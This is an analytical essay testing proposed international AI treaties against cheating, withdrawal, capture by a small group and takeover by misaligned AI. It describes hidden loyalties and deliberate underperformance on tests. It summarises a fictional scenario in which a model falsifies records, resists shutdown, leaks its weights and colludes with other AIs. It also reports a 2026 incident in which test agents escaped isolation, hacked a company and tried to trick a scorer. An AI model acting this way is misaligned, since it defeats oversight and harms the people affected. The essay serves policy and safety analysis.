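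A cheat could also learn from a legal model without stealing it, by training a weaker model on its outputs, a method called distillation. Plan A makes its legal models widely available, so a covert project could presumably collect outputs through front companies. The organisation has some safeguards against this but wants better ways to limit how much a cheat could gain.

Leaked algorithms could also keep a covert project from falling further behind, however slowly it did its own research. Under Total Research Transparency, most of them wouldn't need to leak, because companies would have to publish them. Suppose methods improve threefold each year and the covert project gets every improvement. With 30 times less compute than the leaders, it could match any model they trained about three years later. With 200 times less, it would take almost five years. In each case, the project would stay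 the same number of years behind, and could catch up if the leaders stopped to work on safety.

Plan A proposes steering companies towards progress that comes from larger training runs and methods that work only at large scale. A covert project could read about a training run on a billion chips but couldn't copy it. This should limit what covert projects gain from ordinary improvements, but it wouldn't help much if someone published a completely new approach that worked on a small cluster. Plan A considers that unlikely because researchers have tried for years to build systems that learn as efficiently as brains and haven't yet succeeded.

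The longer a covert project takes, the less likely it is to stay hidden. If inspectors and informants had a 15% chance of discovering it each year, it would have about a 10% chance of surviving undetected for 14 years. If stolen weights cut the time to 3.5 years, that chance would rise to 57%. The 15% is invented, but a shorter project would be more likely to escape detection at any constant rate. Guarding weights therefore also makes inspections more effective, because cheats who can't steal them have to stay hidden for longer.

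### Whether cheating would pay

The estimate of less than 10% isn't enough to support the scenario's conclusion that a covert project wouldn't be worth trying. A state with a 10% chance of winning and a 60% chance of getting caught would still gain on average if it valued winning more than six times as much as avoiding getting caught. A government that thought superintelligence would settle its rivalry with the United States for good might well value winning that highly.

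The reader who quoted the estimate also objected that slowing America could be a goal in itself for China, which is behind. China could sign Plan A, continue its covert project, and benefit from the American slowdown even if the project failed. One reply is that China would get the same slowdown if it signed and complied, without the risk of sanctions or attack. The slowdown therefore gives China a reason to join but not much reason to cheat.

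The reply works less well if China doubts that the deal will last. A hidden project could leave China better placed when the agreement ends, even if the project never wins. China could also gain if its companies legally caught up with American ones while the Americans waited. The United States would then have given up part of its lead for a few years of safety research. That may be a good trade, but an American president would have to defend it to voters who had been told that nobody could cheat on the deal.

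Fear should help prevent cheating, but it may not be enough. Even if governments frightened enough to sign such a deal wouldn't want to build the dangerous system themselves, as some people think, each might still want an AI slightly more powerful than the agreed limit while hoping that the other side kept to it.

How much cheaters could gain also depends on the agreement. A covert project with 100,000 chips might produce a system no better than the ones everyone can already use legally under Plan A, whereas the same system could be the most capable in the world under a long halt. But after a long halt, the cheaters would have few robots and little advanced computing to draw on. They might have to build factories and drones before they could turn their AI into military power, and other countries would probably notice. This would provide less protection if an AI could do decisive damage without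 new factories, for instance through cyberattacks.

### Dry tinder

If the deal collapses, a former party can use the declared chips, so it doesn't need hidden ones. This is the danger behind Tom Davidson's "dry tinder" criticism of Plan A.

Hamamoto reports that world compute in the scenario grows to 60 billion H100-equivalents by 2034, which is 300 times the 2029 figure. Run in reverse, the compute formula implies that a 300-fold increase would make an intelligence explosion about 85 times faster, turning one year into four days. That estimate is not credible, because experiments take time to run however many chips are available, and returns to research eventually fall. But even a tenfold speed-up would shorten a one-year takeoff to five weeks, and the models would be starting from a much higher level than in 2029.

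The same growth in the number of chips protects Plan A against covert projects. Half a million hidden chips are a serious threat if there are 15 million others, but a trivial one if there are billions. A limit on the total number of chips, which the AI Futures Project thinks would be easier to enforce, would leave fewer chips available if the agreement collapsed, but would make each hidden chip more significant. Testers should therefore test any proposed limit against both collapse and cheating, since a limit chosen to make collapse safer could make cheating more attractive.

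Plan A's main defence is "mutually assured compute destruction", named after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes one option, in which each side holds switches that can disable the other's new chips. The two countries could also build their new data centres within easy reach of each other's forces. In the scenario, China puts its data centres in Canada and the United States puts its own in Mongolia. If the deal failed, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese chips, and China would destroy them first. China could likewise move to seize the American chips in Mongolia. Both sides would lose their hardware, ideally without anyone getting hurt.

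This would have to work almost perfectly. If it destroyed 99% of the 60 billion, the remaining 600 million would still be three times the world's stock in 2029. A state planning to leave might also disable the switches beforehand, or find a pretext to bring some of its chips home. The parties would have to decide in advance who can declare that the deal is over, because a mistake or a bluff could destroy much of the world economy.

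If the destruction did work, it would make a covert project much more valuable. Half a million hidden chips are less than a thousandth of one percent of 60 billion, but they could be the largest stock in the world the day after a complete collapse. A party that expects the deal to fail therefore has a reason to hide some chips, even if it does not intend to use them while the deal lasts.

Destroying chips also can't remove published knowledge. Plan A would bring dozens of companies in many countries to the frontier, so a collapse could leave far more groups able to build superintelligence than there are now. Governments could try to negotiate again while these groups acquired new hardware. A halt that also restricted research would leave them less knowledge to build on. But it would probably also mean less progress on alignment, which is one of the AI Futures Project's main reasons for preferring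 Plan A. The organisation thinks even a well-run halt could plausibly collapse into another race within about a decade.

The MIRI draft has a milder version of the tinder problem, because existing chips can keep running existing models in declared facilities. A state that left the treaty and refused to give up its large clusters would face sanctions and eventually force. That threat might be credible against a small country, but using force against the United States or China would mean attacking a nuclear power's data centres. A tester should ask whether any government would give that order.

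### What earlier treaties suggest

Arms-control treaties are the obvious place to look for evidence on how agreements weaken. Most of them made it fairly easy to leave.

| Agreement | Notice required to leave | How it weakened or ended |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Two years | Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended in 1936 |
| NPT (1970) | Three months | Still in force; North Korea left in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 |
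| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Six months | The United States left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1975) | Three months | Still in force; the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (1987) | Six months | The United States left in 2019, citing Russian violations |
| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | None set | The United States left in 2018, and Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019 |

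The Soviet biological weapons programme is the closest parallel to a covert AI project. It employed tens of thousands of people and continued for well over a decade after the Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors. Western governments learned how large the programme was mainly from scientists who defected, starting in 1989. This supports including people as well as sensors in a verification system, but it also shows that a determined state can hide a very large programme for many years.

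The naval treaties between the two world wars are probably a better guide to how an agreement collapses. In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships, with tonnage for the first three set in the ratio 5:5:3. The treaty stopped an expensive race to build battleships, but navies responded by building large cruisers, which were limited much less tightly. A second treaty in 1930 limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines too. An AI agreement that caps training could similarly push developers towards methods it doesn't limit, such as having models compute for longer when they answer.

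There was some cheating. Japan, for example, declared its Mogami-class cruisers at 8,500 tons, although they were considerably heavier. It also prepared to expand its carrier fleet quickly by designing submarine tenders that could be converted into aircraft carriers. But hidden tonnage didn't bring the treaty system down. Many Japanese officers resented the lower ratio of ships they were allowed, and when Japan couldn't get equality, it gave the required two years' notice and left. In 1937 it secretly began building the battleship *Yamato*, which was almost twice the size the treaty had allowed.

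Inspectors couldn't have prevented Japan's withdrawal, because Japan broke no rule by leaving. Friedman makes the same point about Plan A. Monitoring can show whether a state has violated an obligation, but it can't give the state a reason to keep accepting it as technology, leaders and relative power change. According to Hamamoto, the United States gets 35% of the world's compute and robots in the scenario and China gets 20%, a ratio of about 5 to 2.9, which is slightly worse for China than the naval ratio was for Japan. China might accept this ratio at first, since it starts from behind, but come to hate it ten years later.

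The parties could reduce this risk by agreeing on dates to renegotiate the shares, or on a fixed schedule for the shares to converge. Both options would require the United States to accept in advance that its lead will shrink, though it might still prefer that to a rival leaving the agreement.

Six treaties are too few to give a reliable rate of collapse, and these six are famous partly because something went wrong with them. The paper's estimate of about a 50% risk of collapse by 2040 at least gives a number to test. If the agreement starts in 2030 and the risk is constant, that is about 6.7% a year. At that rate an agreement would have a one in four chance of lasting twenty years, which would be a serious problem for a halt with no end date. But a constant rate is a crude assumption. Parties might become more committed as they built institutions together, or less so as memories of the original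 scare faded.

History is least helpful for judging how quickly a departure becomes dangerous. Battleships took years to build, in shipyards that rivals could see. After Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, its rivals had two years before the limits ended, and more time before the new Japanese ships were ready, to build ships of their own. North Korea took more than three years to test a weapon after it left the NPT. A state leaving an AI agreement might already own everything it needs and could redirect its chips within hours. Under the old treaties, the other side had time to catch up, so their notice periods are a poor model for an AI agreement unless the departing state actually has to switch off its clusters before the notice period begins.

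## Capture by one person or a small group

The tests for cheating and withdrawal treated each state as a single player pursuing its national interest. But a president, a chief executive or the head of a treaty body may want personal power, and may capture an institution without visibly changing its offices, votes or paperwork.

### What counts as capture

A state that cheats on the agreement usually does so to gain an advantage over other states, but someone who captures a state may not need to break the agreement. Inspectors could find every chip where it should be while the country turns into a dictatorship.

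Economists use the term "regulatory capture" for an industry winning over the agency that supervises it, which is a milder problem than one person or a small group taking control. An industry can do this through lobbying or the prospect of well-paid jobs for former officials. The result is usually lax rules and protected profits, and a court or a new government can often reverse it. An AI treaty would be vulnerable to regulatory capture because many of its inspectors would probably come from the companies they inspect, such as chipmakers.

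Power can also become concentrated lawfully, for example when a party wins a huge majority or a company outsells its rivals. This can be hard to tell apart from capture, because some elected leaders dismantle the checks on their power one at a time, often legally. A tester could ask whether voters, courts, shareholders or other treaty members could still remove the person or group in charge, and whether they would find out in time that they needed to.

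### How AI could make a coup easier

The most detailed account of the danger is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. The report describes three ways AI could help a person or small group seize power once it surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking.

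**AI workforces loyal to one leader.** Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse an order, leak it or carry it out slowly. Soldiers in established democracies rarely attempt coups, partly because each expects the others to stay loyal to the constitution. If AI systems that obey the leader replace soldiers, officials and workers, the leader no longer has to persuade anyone. Strikes also become ineffective, and the leader can eventually replace even the allies who helped with the coup.

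A plot is also easier to keep secret when fewer people are involved. Suppose, for illustration, that everyone who knows about a plot has an independent 1% chance of exposing it. A plot that needs 1,000 people would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of staying secret, while one that needs 50 would have a 61% chance.

AI systems wouldn't have this kind of loyalty by default. Forethought expects developers to face pressure to make AI systems follow the law, especially those used in the armed forces. But in a crisis, a government might rush out military robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without having settled which takes priority.

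**Hidden loyalties.** An AI system could appear to serve an institution while secretly working for someone else. A chief executive might replace the company's engineers with obedient AI systems and order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation could do the same to its successors, and the army might eventually buy one of them. Researchers have already trained models that hide their aims. As of 2025 the deception was crude and very hard to insert without colleagues noticing, but automating AI research would leave fewer people in a position to notice.

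A few people might have exclusive access to AI systems far better than anyone else's. Companies already use models internally for months before releasing them, and that could become an enormous lead if AI research speeds up. Security rules might keep dangerous capabilities from ordinary staff but not from the chief executive or the president. Those capabilities could help someone hack into a country's military systems or secretly build an army of drones. The attacker might not need to control most of the armed forces, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when nobody else intervened.

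The mechanisms reinforce one another. For example, a secretly loyal model could deliberately do badly on tests so outsiders wouldn't know how capable it was.

The evidence for the three mechanisms is uneven. A long historical record supports the idea that human reluctance restrains rulers. Hidden loyalties are more speculative because methods for detecting them will also improve, and Forethought doesn't claim to know whether detection or concealment will prevail.

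The proposed safeguards include rules that AI systems should obey the law and refuse to help insert hidden loyalties, and that nobody should command enough military AI to stage a coup. Auditors should examine a model's training data and code as well as its behaviour. Developers should also record a digital fingerprint of the weights straight after training and keep copies in several places, so that others can detect later tampering. Legislators from all the main parties, independent auditors and a large number of employees should know what the best systems can do, and several of these groups should have access to those systems.

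A leader strong enough to attempt a coup might simply remove these safeguards. The report's reply is that neither side can rewrite a contract between a government and an AI company on its own, and that many leaders would try to seize power only if they got an easy chance. This is a fairly good reason to expect fewer attempts, but it gives little protection against a determined leader who already controls the company and the police.

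### Capture at three levels

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft agreement lists enough powers for a reader to work out what would happen if someone captured a company, a signatory government or the treaty's technical body.

| Power in the MIRI draft | Captured company | Captured government on the Council | Captured technical body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections | Inspectors still come, but a model may hide its abilities from them | Can veto challenge inspections on its own soil | Can overlook friends and scrutinise rivals |
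| Licences for training | Still needs approval from both inspectors | Can refuse approval to any company, including its critics | Can grant exceptions to friends |
| Chip tracking | Shows where the chips are, not who commands the AI | Knows where its opponents' chips are | Can approve or block chip transfers |
| Enforcement | Its government can step in | Can block Council penalties against itself | Can feed false evidence to states that may use force |
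| Shutdown | The technical body can pause its training runs | Can veto a pause, or switch off rivals at home | Can pause rivals' runs and ignore friends' |

The draft works best against the capture of a company. Its main protection is the halt on training stronger models, which prevents a chief executive from gaining exclusive access to them. Scher and colleagues think the agreement carries less risk of authoritarian rule than the current trajectory. That is plausible for companies but less clearly true for governments, because the agreement would give them new powers.

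Under Plan A, the danger from a captured company grows as the ceiling on capability rises. Published algorithms would make it harder for a company to pull far ahead, but they wouldn't necessarily reveal a hidden loyalty in a model, because someone could plant it through the training data.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) suggests that the chief executive of the first company to build AGI could also escape the board's control by outwitting it, colluding with it or ignoring it. But a company is less likely than a government to dominate the world, because its country's government has far more force and can take it over.

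Hastings-Woodhouse describes some useful safeguards for a government-run project that would also suit a company. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause, a board of technical experts would have binding authority over new training runs, and anyone who disagreed on safety grounds could stay anonymous by having a representative argue their case. But most of these safeguards depend on human staff, and if AI systems replace the engineers, nobody may be left to dissent. A treaty could therefore make each licence conditional on several separate teams of people keeping access to the best models and to the records of how others use them.

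### A head of state who obeys every limit

Suppose a president wins a fair election in one of the two Council states while the MIRI draft is in force. The president replaces civil servants with an existing AI model, which government technicians have adjusted to put presidential orders above the agencies' own rules. The adjustment takes 10²¹ FLOP, a tenth of the amount that requires permission. The model reads citizens' messages, picks out opponents and finds a tax offence to charge each of them with. Another copy takes over the electoral commission's work. Two years later, the president dissolves the legislature and police drones clear the streets.

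Throughout, the chip register is accurate, and inspectors find only existing models running in declared data centres, which the draft allows. No new training run needs a licence. Other states have no right to take Protective Actions, because nobody is trying to build ASI. The agreement still does what it was written to do, so whether it has failed depends on how the testers defined failure. It passes if they counted only the creation of ASI, but fails if they also counted permanent rule by one person, even though nobody has broken a clause.

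The halt makes the president's task harder, because the AI can't design new weapons or outsmart every rival. But surveillance and selective prosecution need much less capable systems, and other parts of the agreement would help the president. The president's opponents can't keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, so whoever controls the police can cut off nearly all large-scale computing in the country. Article IX also requires a national agency to enforce the research restrictions, and that agency might hold interview records and employment histories for most of the country's AI researchers. After the coup, the president keeps the state's veto on the Council.

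Inspectors could compare the fingerprint of each model a government uses with that of the version independent auditors tested. This would expose secret changes, but it wouldn't stop a president who changed a model openly and had the votes to do it. Governments would probably accept such checks for tax offices long before accepting them for the armed forces, where the checks would matter most.

Plan A has a harder version of the same problem. By the mid-2030s, a head of state could legally use AI systems as good as the best human experts. The other side's auditors would be inside the data centres and could see a great deal, but each country regulates its own companies. It isn't clear that an American auditor could object to how the Chinese government used a permitted model at home, or vice versa.

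### A treaty director with valid powers

In the earlier test of the emergency clause, a captured Director-General raised the training limits for a friendly faction. A more careful director would never loosen any restriction. Suppose the director secretly supports one party in a large member state where several AI companies support the opposition.

The director pauses the opposition companies' training runs over worrying test results, and each pause is within the technical body's powers. The evidence stays secret because Article XIII makes the details of model tests confidential by default, and only the director can release them. The technical body takes months to approve chip transfers to the same companies. It also sends a friendly government a false anonymous tip about a hidden project in a third country, and the agreement requires the body to protect the tip's source. The government destroys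 a data centre there, and the Council reviews the attack afterwards.

Either the United States or China could have vetoed the body's own decisions, but only if it noticed and cared. If the director's party governs one of them, that government will be happy to see its domestic opponents suffer. The other may not want to spend political capital on a foreign company's paused training run. Countries outside the Council have no veto.

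In the earlier version of the treaty, published with Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Article III allows the Executive Council to recall the Director-General. That is a valuable check, but the same article lets the Director-General create and disband technical divisions, including the one for legal affairs and compliance. Closing that division should require the council's agreement, because it is the office most likely to catch misconduct by the Director-General.

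Reviewing decisions one at a time may not reveal the abuse, because each has a respectable reason, but the pattern across them might. Suppose the opposition's supporters own 20% of the monitored companies, but seven of the director's ten pauses apply to those companies. If each pause had a 20% chance of hitting one of them, seven or more hits would happen by luck less than once in a thousand times. This wouldn't prove guilt, because those companies might have been more reckless than the rest. But it would justify an outside investigation, which could happen only if the treaty required the body to publish a log of its pauses, refusals and inspections. The treaty could also require officials to choose routine inspection targets by lottery and to let a separate panel see the evidence behind any long pause.

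### Who may start a project and who may stop one

Voting rules can limit the damage from capture, but the best rule for starting a project differs from the best rule for stopping it. Suppose a treaty has five members, each with an independent 10% chance of capture. The chance that at least one is captured is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The chance that at least three are captured is 0.86%, and the chance that all five are is 0.001%.

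If approving an action takes *k* votes, captured members can approve it on their own only if there are at least *k* of them. They can block it if fewer than *k* honest members remain.

| Votes needed | Captured members could act alone | Captured members could block the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.046% |
| 3 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 4 | 0.046% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

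The middle column matters more for decisions to start a dangerous project, because a blocked project can usually wait. This favours requiring four or five votes to start one. The right-hand column matters more for decisions to stop a project, because failing to stop it could be irreversible, which favours requiring only one or two votes.

Making projects easy to stop also creates a risk of blackmail. If any one member can shut down a laboratory, there is a 41% chance that somebody could use the threat of a shutdown as blackmail. Requiring two votes cuts this to 8.1%, and leaves less than a 1 in 2,000 chance that captured members could prevent a shutdown. The members could also make each stop expire after a month unless a third member supports it, although a captured majority could then wait for the stop to expire.

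These figures probably overstate how well captured members would work together, since three members controlled by three rival dictators might not agree on anything.

If each of the MIRI draft's two Council members has the same 10% chance of being captured, there is a 19% chance that at least one is captured and a 1% chance that both are. Both would have to be captured to force through a medium-sized training run, but one captured member could block a challenge inspection. The rule for approving training runs is therefore reasonable, but the rule for inspections is badly exposed to capture. Other states could still take Protective Actions, but threatening an attack is a poor substitute for a working inspection.

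### When every member has the same supplier

The arithmetic above assumes that the captures are independent, which is false if all five governments rely on AI from the same company to advise their leaders, guard their networks and check one another's reports. Suppose there is a 2% chance that this company's systems have a hidden loyalty, and that this would be enough to capture all five governments. The chance that all five are captured then rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 50. Even a 0.1% chance of a hidden loyalty would make capture of all five about a hundred times more likely than if the captures were independent.

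No voting rule can fix this, because all five votes depend on the same hidden loyalty. Adding members doesn't help either if they buy from the same company. Forethought recommends that armed forces buy from several independent AI projects, and warns that having five weapons makers offers little protection if they all use the same project's AI to design their products. Treaty members could apply the same idea by requiring at least two unrelated suppliers for systems that count votes, control shutdown switches or analyse inspection data.

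Some treaties would create the common supplier. If an international laboratory is the only place allowed to build advanced AI, every member will depend on its models, and no outsider will know enough to audit them well. The MIRI draft would instead leave existing models from many companies in use and give auditors years to study them, which should help the auditors find any loyalty that was already there.

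### Brakes built into an international project

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project designed to guard against capture. Nine founding countries would form a coalition led by the United States and modelled on Intelsat, which built the first global communications satellite network. Forethought describes the proposal as a work in progress. It belongs to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which is based on the idea that other countries need real influence over only a few decisions, while the United States runs the project day to day.

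The United States would have 52% of the votes and half of the data centres. The leaders of all nine founding members would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If the technology allows it, the project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, at least six of whom would have to agree to unlock them. The draft treaty says that the rules for the AI's behaviour should prevent loyalty to any one country or person, which directly addresses the danger of a coup.

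If each founder has a 10% chance of being captured, there is a 61% chance that at least one captured government could flip a switch, assuming one is enough. The chance that captured governments could unlock the weights by themselves is about 1 in 16,000. The project would therefore be hard to steal but fairly easy to sabotage, which seems better than the reverse.

However, the nine founders do not have equal power. A captured American government would win every ordinary vote, and it could try to disable the switches in the half of the data centres that would be on its soil. Dividing the weights protects a model only while it is stored. Somebody has to unlock the model to use it, which gives the host country a chance to copy it unless the hardware is very secure.

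The voting rule for major decisions, such as releasing a model or changing the limits on its behaviour, also needs fixing. The proposal's summary requires two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, but the draft treaty text leaves out the second condition. Companies may buy shares but can't vote. If they bought all of the 23% on offer and only countries' shares counted, the United States would have 52 of the 77 votes (67.5%), enough to make every major decision alone. Adding the founders' condition to the treaty text would prevent this.

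The case for involving several governments is that the others can resist if one becomes authoritarian. Forethought also wants the arrangement to be temporary, because people will understand the problem better later. Under the draft, it would be replaced no more than five years after AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. This deadline prevents a bad structure from lasting forever, but it also lets a faction know when it needs to have enough governments on its side.

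### The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a 2026 proposal, goes further in dividing the power to stop AI development. States would move most advanced computing into a few secure sites run by a new body, the International Organization Controlling Compute Resources. This organisation would develop AI for all its members and monitor how they used it. If a member misused AI, the organisation could cut off that member's access to the best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to computing in general.

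The members could also act against the organisation. A minimum share of them, perhaps 30% or higher, could together switch off the computing sites remotely. As a last resort, a state with suitable weapons could attack a site on its own, and the sites would be far from cities to limit casualties. According to the proposal, these two measures would guard against tyranny by the organisation or anyone else.

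In a group of ten members, three votes would be enough for a shutdown. If each member had an independent 10% chance of being captured, the probability that at least eight were captured, enough to prevent a shutdown, would be less than one in two million. The probability that at least three were captured, enough to cause a wrongful shutdown, would be about 7%. The members would therefore have a good chance of stopping someone who visibly seized the organisation.

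The strategy works less well against a quiet capture. Every member would use AI from the same organisation, so one hidden loyalty could affect the people who monitor the sites, the advisers who interpret the evidence and the networks that carry the shutdown signal. A military strike would avoid the organisation's channels, but a government would still have to recognise the danger and trust its weapons. It may also have to attack a site hosted by a nuclear power. Each member would be safer if it kept a monitoring team, a shutdown signal and some weapons that didn't depend on the organisation's AI.

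The strategy would only partly protect against the law-abiding president. The organisation could refuse to let its AI replace an electoral commission, which is more than the MIRI draft or Plan A offers. But if the president had already replaced most of the civil service with AI, cutting off the AI might stop pensions and close hospitals, so the other members might hesitate. The organisation would also return more computing to national control as trust grew, which would make a leader who waited harder to restrain. The strategy would make some kinds of tyranny much harder, but it would not reliably prevent them.

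### Whether a treaty should be expected to stop coups

Some people will object that preventing coups is a job for constitutions, not arms-control agreements. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and nobody considers them a failure of the nuclear treaties. States may also refuse to sign an agreement that lets foreigners judge their politics. China would not accept American inspectors deciding whether its government was legitimate, and many Americans would object to Chinese inspectors judging theirs. If a coup clause kept either country out, the world could lose a treaty that would have prevented something worse than a coup.

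The objection is persuasive against making a treaty responsible for democracy in every member state, but it is weaker when the treaty itself gives a would-be dictator new tools. The MIRI draft would gather a country's chips into a few places and put its AI researchers under official supervision. With an exclusive laboratory, one supplier's loyalty would decide whether a takeover succeeded. Drafters can limit these effects without judging anyone's politics. For example, they could require different officials to control the chip register and the shutdown switches, and allow governments to use researchers' records only to enforce the research rules.

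A coup in a leading AI state would also threaten other countries. Forethought argues that rapid AI progress could make one country so dominant that whoever seized power there might effectively control the rest of the world. Other treaty members therefore have a selfish reason to worry about a coup, even if they don't care how that country governs itself.

After a coup, a member could keep its vote on everything except loosening limits and approving new training runs. Those decisions would wait until the other members were satisfied about who was giving the orders. Suspending the member's vote entirely, much as the African Union suspends governments that take power unconstitutionally, would leave the other superpower in sole charge of a two-member Council. A captured treaty body could also use full suspension to silence an honest government by falsely declaring a coup.

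## Takeover by AI systems

The failures examined so far all began with people who cheated, left the agreement or seized power. A treaty can also fail while every party obeys it, if an AI system is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Developers don't write a model's aims into it, and Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can say with certainty why a trained model makes a particular choice. A misaligned system might seize control to stop people from building a competitor, or push people aside because it was using the world's resources for something else.

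### A dangerous system that predates the treaty

In the early-arrival test, AGI arrives before the treaty, so limits on training come too late and the parties have to police how people use models. Scher and colleagues add that a model able to do much of the work of AI development could find more efficient algorithms that would offset the restrictions on hardware.

Copies of a model are a further problem. A model with a trillion weights takes up about one terabyte at one byte per weight, so it fits on a portable drive. It could just about run on sixteen H100s, which have about 1.3 terabytes of memory in total and form a cluster small enough to escape monitoring under the MIRI draft. One copy on sixteen chips is much less dangerous than a hundred thousand copies in a data centre, but it could keep working while inspectors correctly reported that every large cluster was in order.

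### Permitted systems that grow more dangerous

A fixed compute threshold gradually becomes less effective, which gives some warning. Scher and colleagues worry more about an innovation that makes much better use of fine-tuning, or of the computing a model does while it answers, because it might come with little warning. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a reply to a similar concern states that such sudden leaps, made with far less compute than frontier models use, have been rare. Their rarity is somewhat reassuring for a ten-year plan, but less so for a halt that has to last several decades.

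A model can also become more dangerous without any change to its weights. Its operators might let it reason for longer, run thousands of copies that cooperate, or remove the software that screens its actions.

### AI systems that help run the treaty

Governments will have good reasons to use AI in running a treaty. Negotiators will want advice, and inspectors will have far more records than people can read. If the AI advisers or monitors are misaligned, the treaty's staff may unknowingly act on false information.

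Misalignment differs from a hidden loyalty planted by a person because there is no human plotter to catch. Buying AI systems from several suppliers is also a weaker defence. It helps against one dishonest supplier, but misaligned systems from different companies may have more to gain from cooperating with each other than from serving the people they work for.

### A treaty that AI systems negotiate

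AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) follows all three routes to a single treaty. It is a constructed scenario, not evidence that these events will happen.

In 2027, three American companies are racing, with OpenBrain about a month ahead. Its best model, Agent-4, secretly works to make its successors serve its own aims. When researchers become suspicious, the government has Agent-4 and a rival company's model, Elara-3, test each other for misalignment. Elara-3 correctly finds that Agent-4 is misaligned, but Agent-4 has altered its records, and human scientists find the results ambiguous. The president decides that Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned and orders OpenBrain to shut it down. By then, Agent-4 has let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and has allied itself with China's leading model, later called Deep-2.

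| Date | What governments do | What the AI systems do |
|---|---|---|
| November 2027 | More than a dozen begin using Agent-4 to keep up with the United States | Agent-4 spreads its weights online and gets into military software |
| December 2027 | The United States, China and a few others sign an arms-control treaty | Agent-4, Deep-2 and Elara-3 settle terms among themselves |
| Early 2028 | They shut down about 90% of AI computing | They advise every government to stay in the treaty |
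| Late 2028 | They replace the ban on AI progress with a speed limit | Consensus-1, which the three designed, runs on most AI chips |

For the first few months, inspectors can check compliance visually. Most data centres are switched off, and workers have cut the fast connections between the remaining chips so that nobody can train a model on them. Only 13% of AI computing had been serving outside users, so many services survive, although the economy suffers badly. Factories then produce chips that can run only Consensus-1, an AI built to enforce the treaty.

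Consensus-1 also enforces a second, secret agreement. Deep-2 gets half of outer space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 manages the last quarter for the United States and its allies. Elara-3 tells the White House, which accepts the agreement because the other two systems have built up weapons and are prepared to use them. Deep-2 never tells China's leaders, who eventually lose power as a result. So three AI systems in effect negotiate the treaty, a fourth enforces it, and the story mentions no government breaking it.

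No government can shut Agent-4 down once its weights are all over the internet in November 2027. Governments can still refuse a deal then, at the risk of a war, but they lose that choice during 2028 as Consensus-1 takes over from the human inspectors. A tester should concentrate on this handover, partly because it would look like good news at the time, as the data centres come back online and the stifling inspections ease.

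A treaty could forbid this step by requiring that people be able to check any enforcement system without help from the AI systems it polices. It could also require that chips stop when a human orders it, whatever software they are running. Governments would need to agree to these rules well before a crisis, because the governments in the story have little bargaining power left by December.

### Which assumptions drive the ending

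The author deliberately changed two things from the organisation's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*: the leading companies are closer together, and Agent-4 resists being shut down. He also made alignment slightly easier, the American government somewhat more competent, and AI systems better at manipulating people. He kept the 2027 date to avoid changing too much at once, but thinks events could unfold similarly in 2030 or 2035. The plot depends more on a fast takeoff than on the date.

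The outcome depends heavily on alignment being easier, which gives the United States an honest adviser that can catch up with the other two. The author admits he is more optimistic about this than his colleagues. If Elara-3 were misaligned too, humans might get no share of space at all.

The ending also depends on how the parties feel about risk. Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their chance of a successful takeover at 10%, while the deal promises them three-quarters of space. If they cared only about their expected share, they would prefer the deal if it had more than about a 13% chance of holding. The American side would probably win a war, and it accepts a quarter only because Elara-3 wants to avoid mass death and would rather have a smaller share than risk everything. A more reckless president might refuse, and the story would then end in war or an American victory.

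The author thinks the deal could plausibly collapse instead, followed by an attempted takeover and a world war. He wrote the version in which it holds largely because that was easier to work out. Two other endings, one without Consensus-1 and one in which it served many nations, ran into problems, and he isn't sure whether that reflects reality or a lack of imagination. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the organisation, finds the shift from upheaval to grand treaty a bit too fast and optimistic, though he takes it seriously.

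The temporary enforcement measures work only because people had invested in verification beforehand. The search for illegal copies of Agent-4 also relies on a way to recognise the model that Agent-4 can't defeat, which the author considers highly uncertain. Without one, inspectors would have to check everything the chips were doing.

### The July 2026 incident

The closest real event to an AI takeover so far was much smaller. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills when AI agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told the agents to do this. An internal research model drove most of the activity, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

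METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had test tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They had already worked out the answers but wrongly believed that the automated scorer would also check how they got them, so they wanted to learn how it worked and trick it into passing them. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

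For some time, OpenAI didn't know what its own systems were doing. An internal team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what this meant, and the tests resumed. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents only on 20 July. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that they had already been cancelled.

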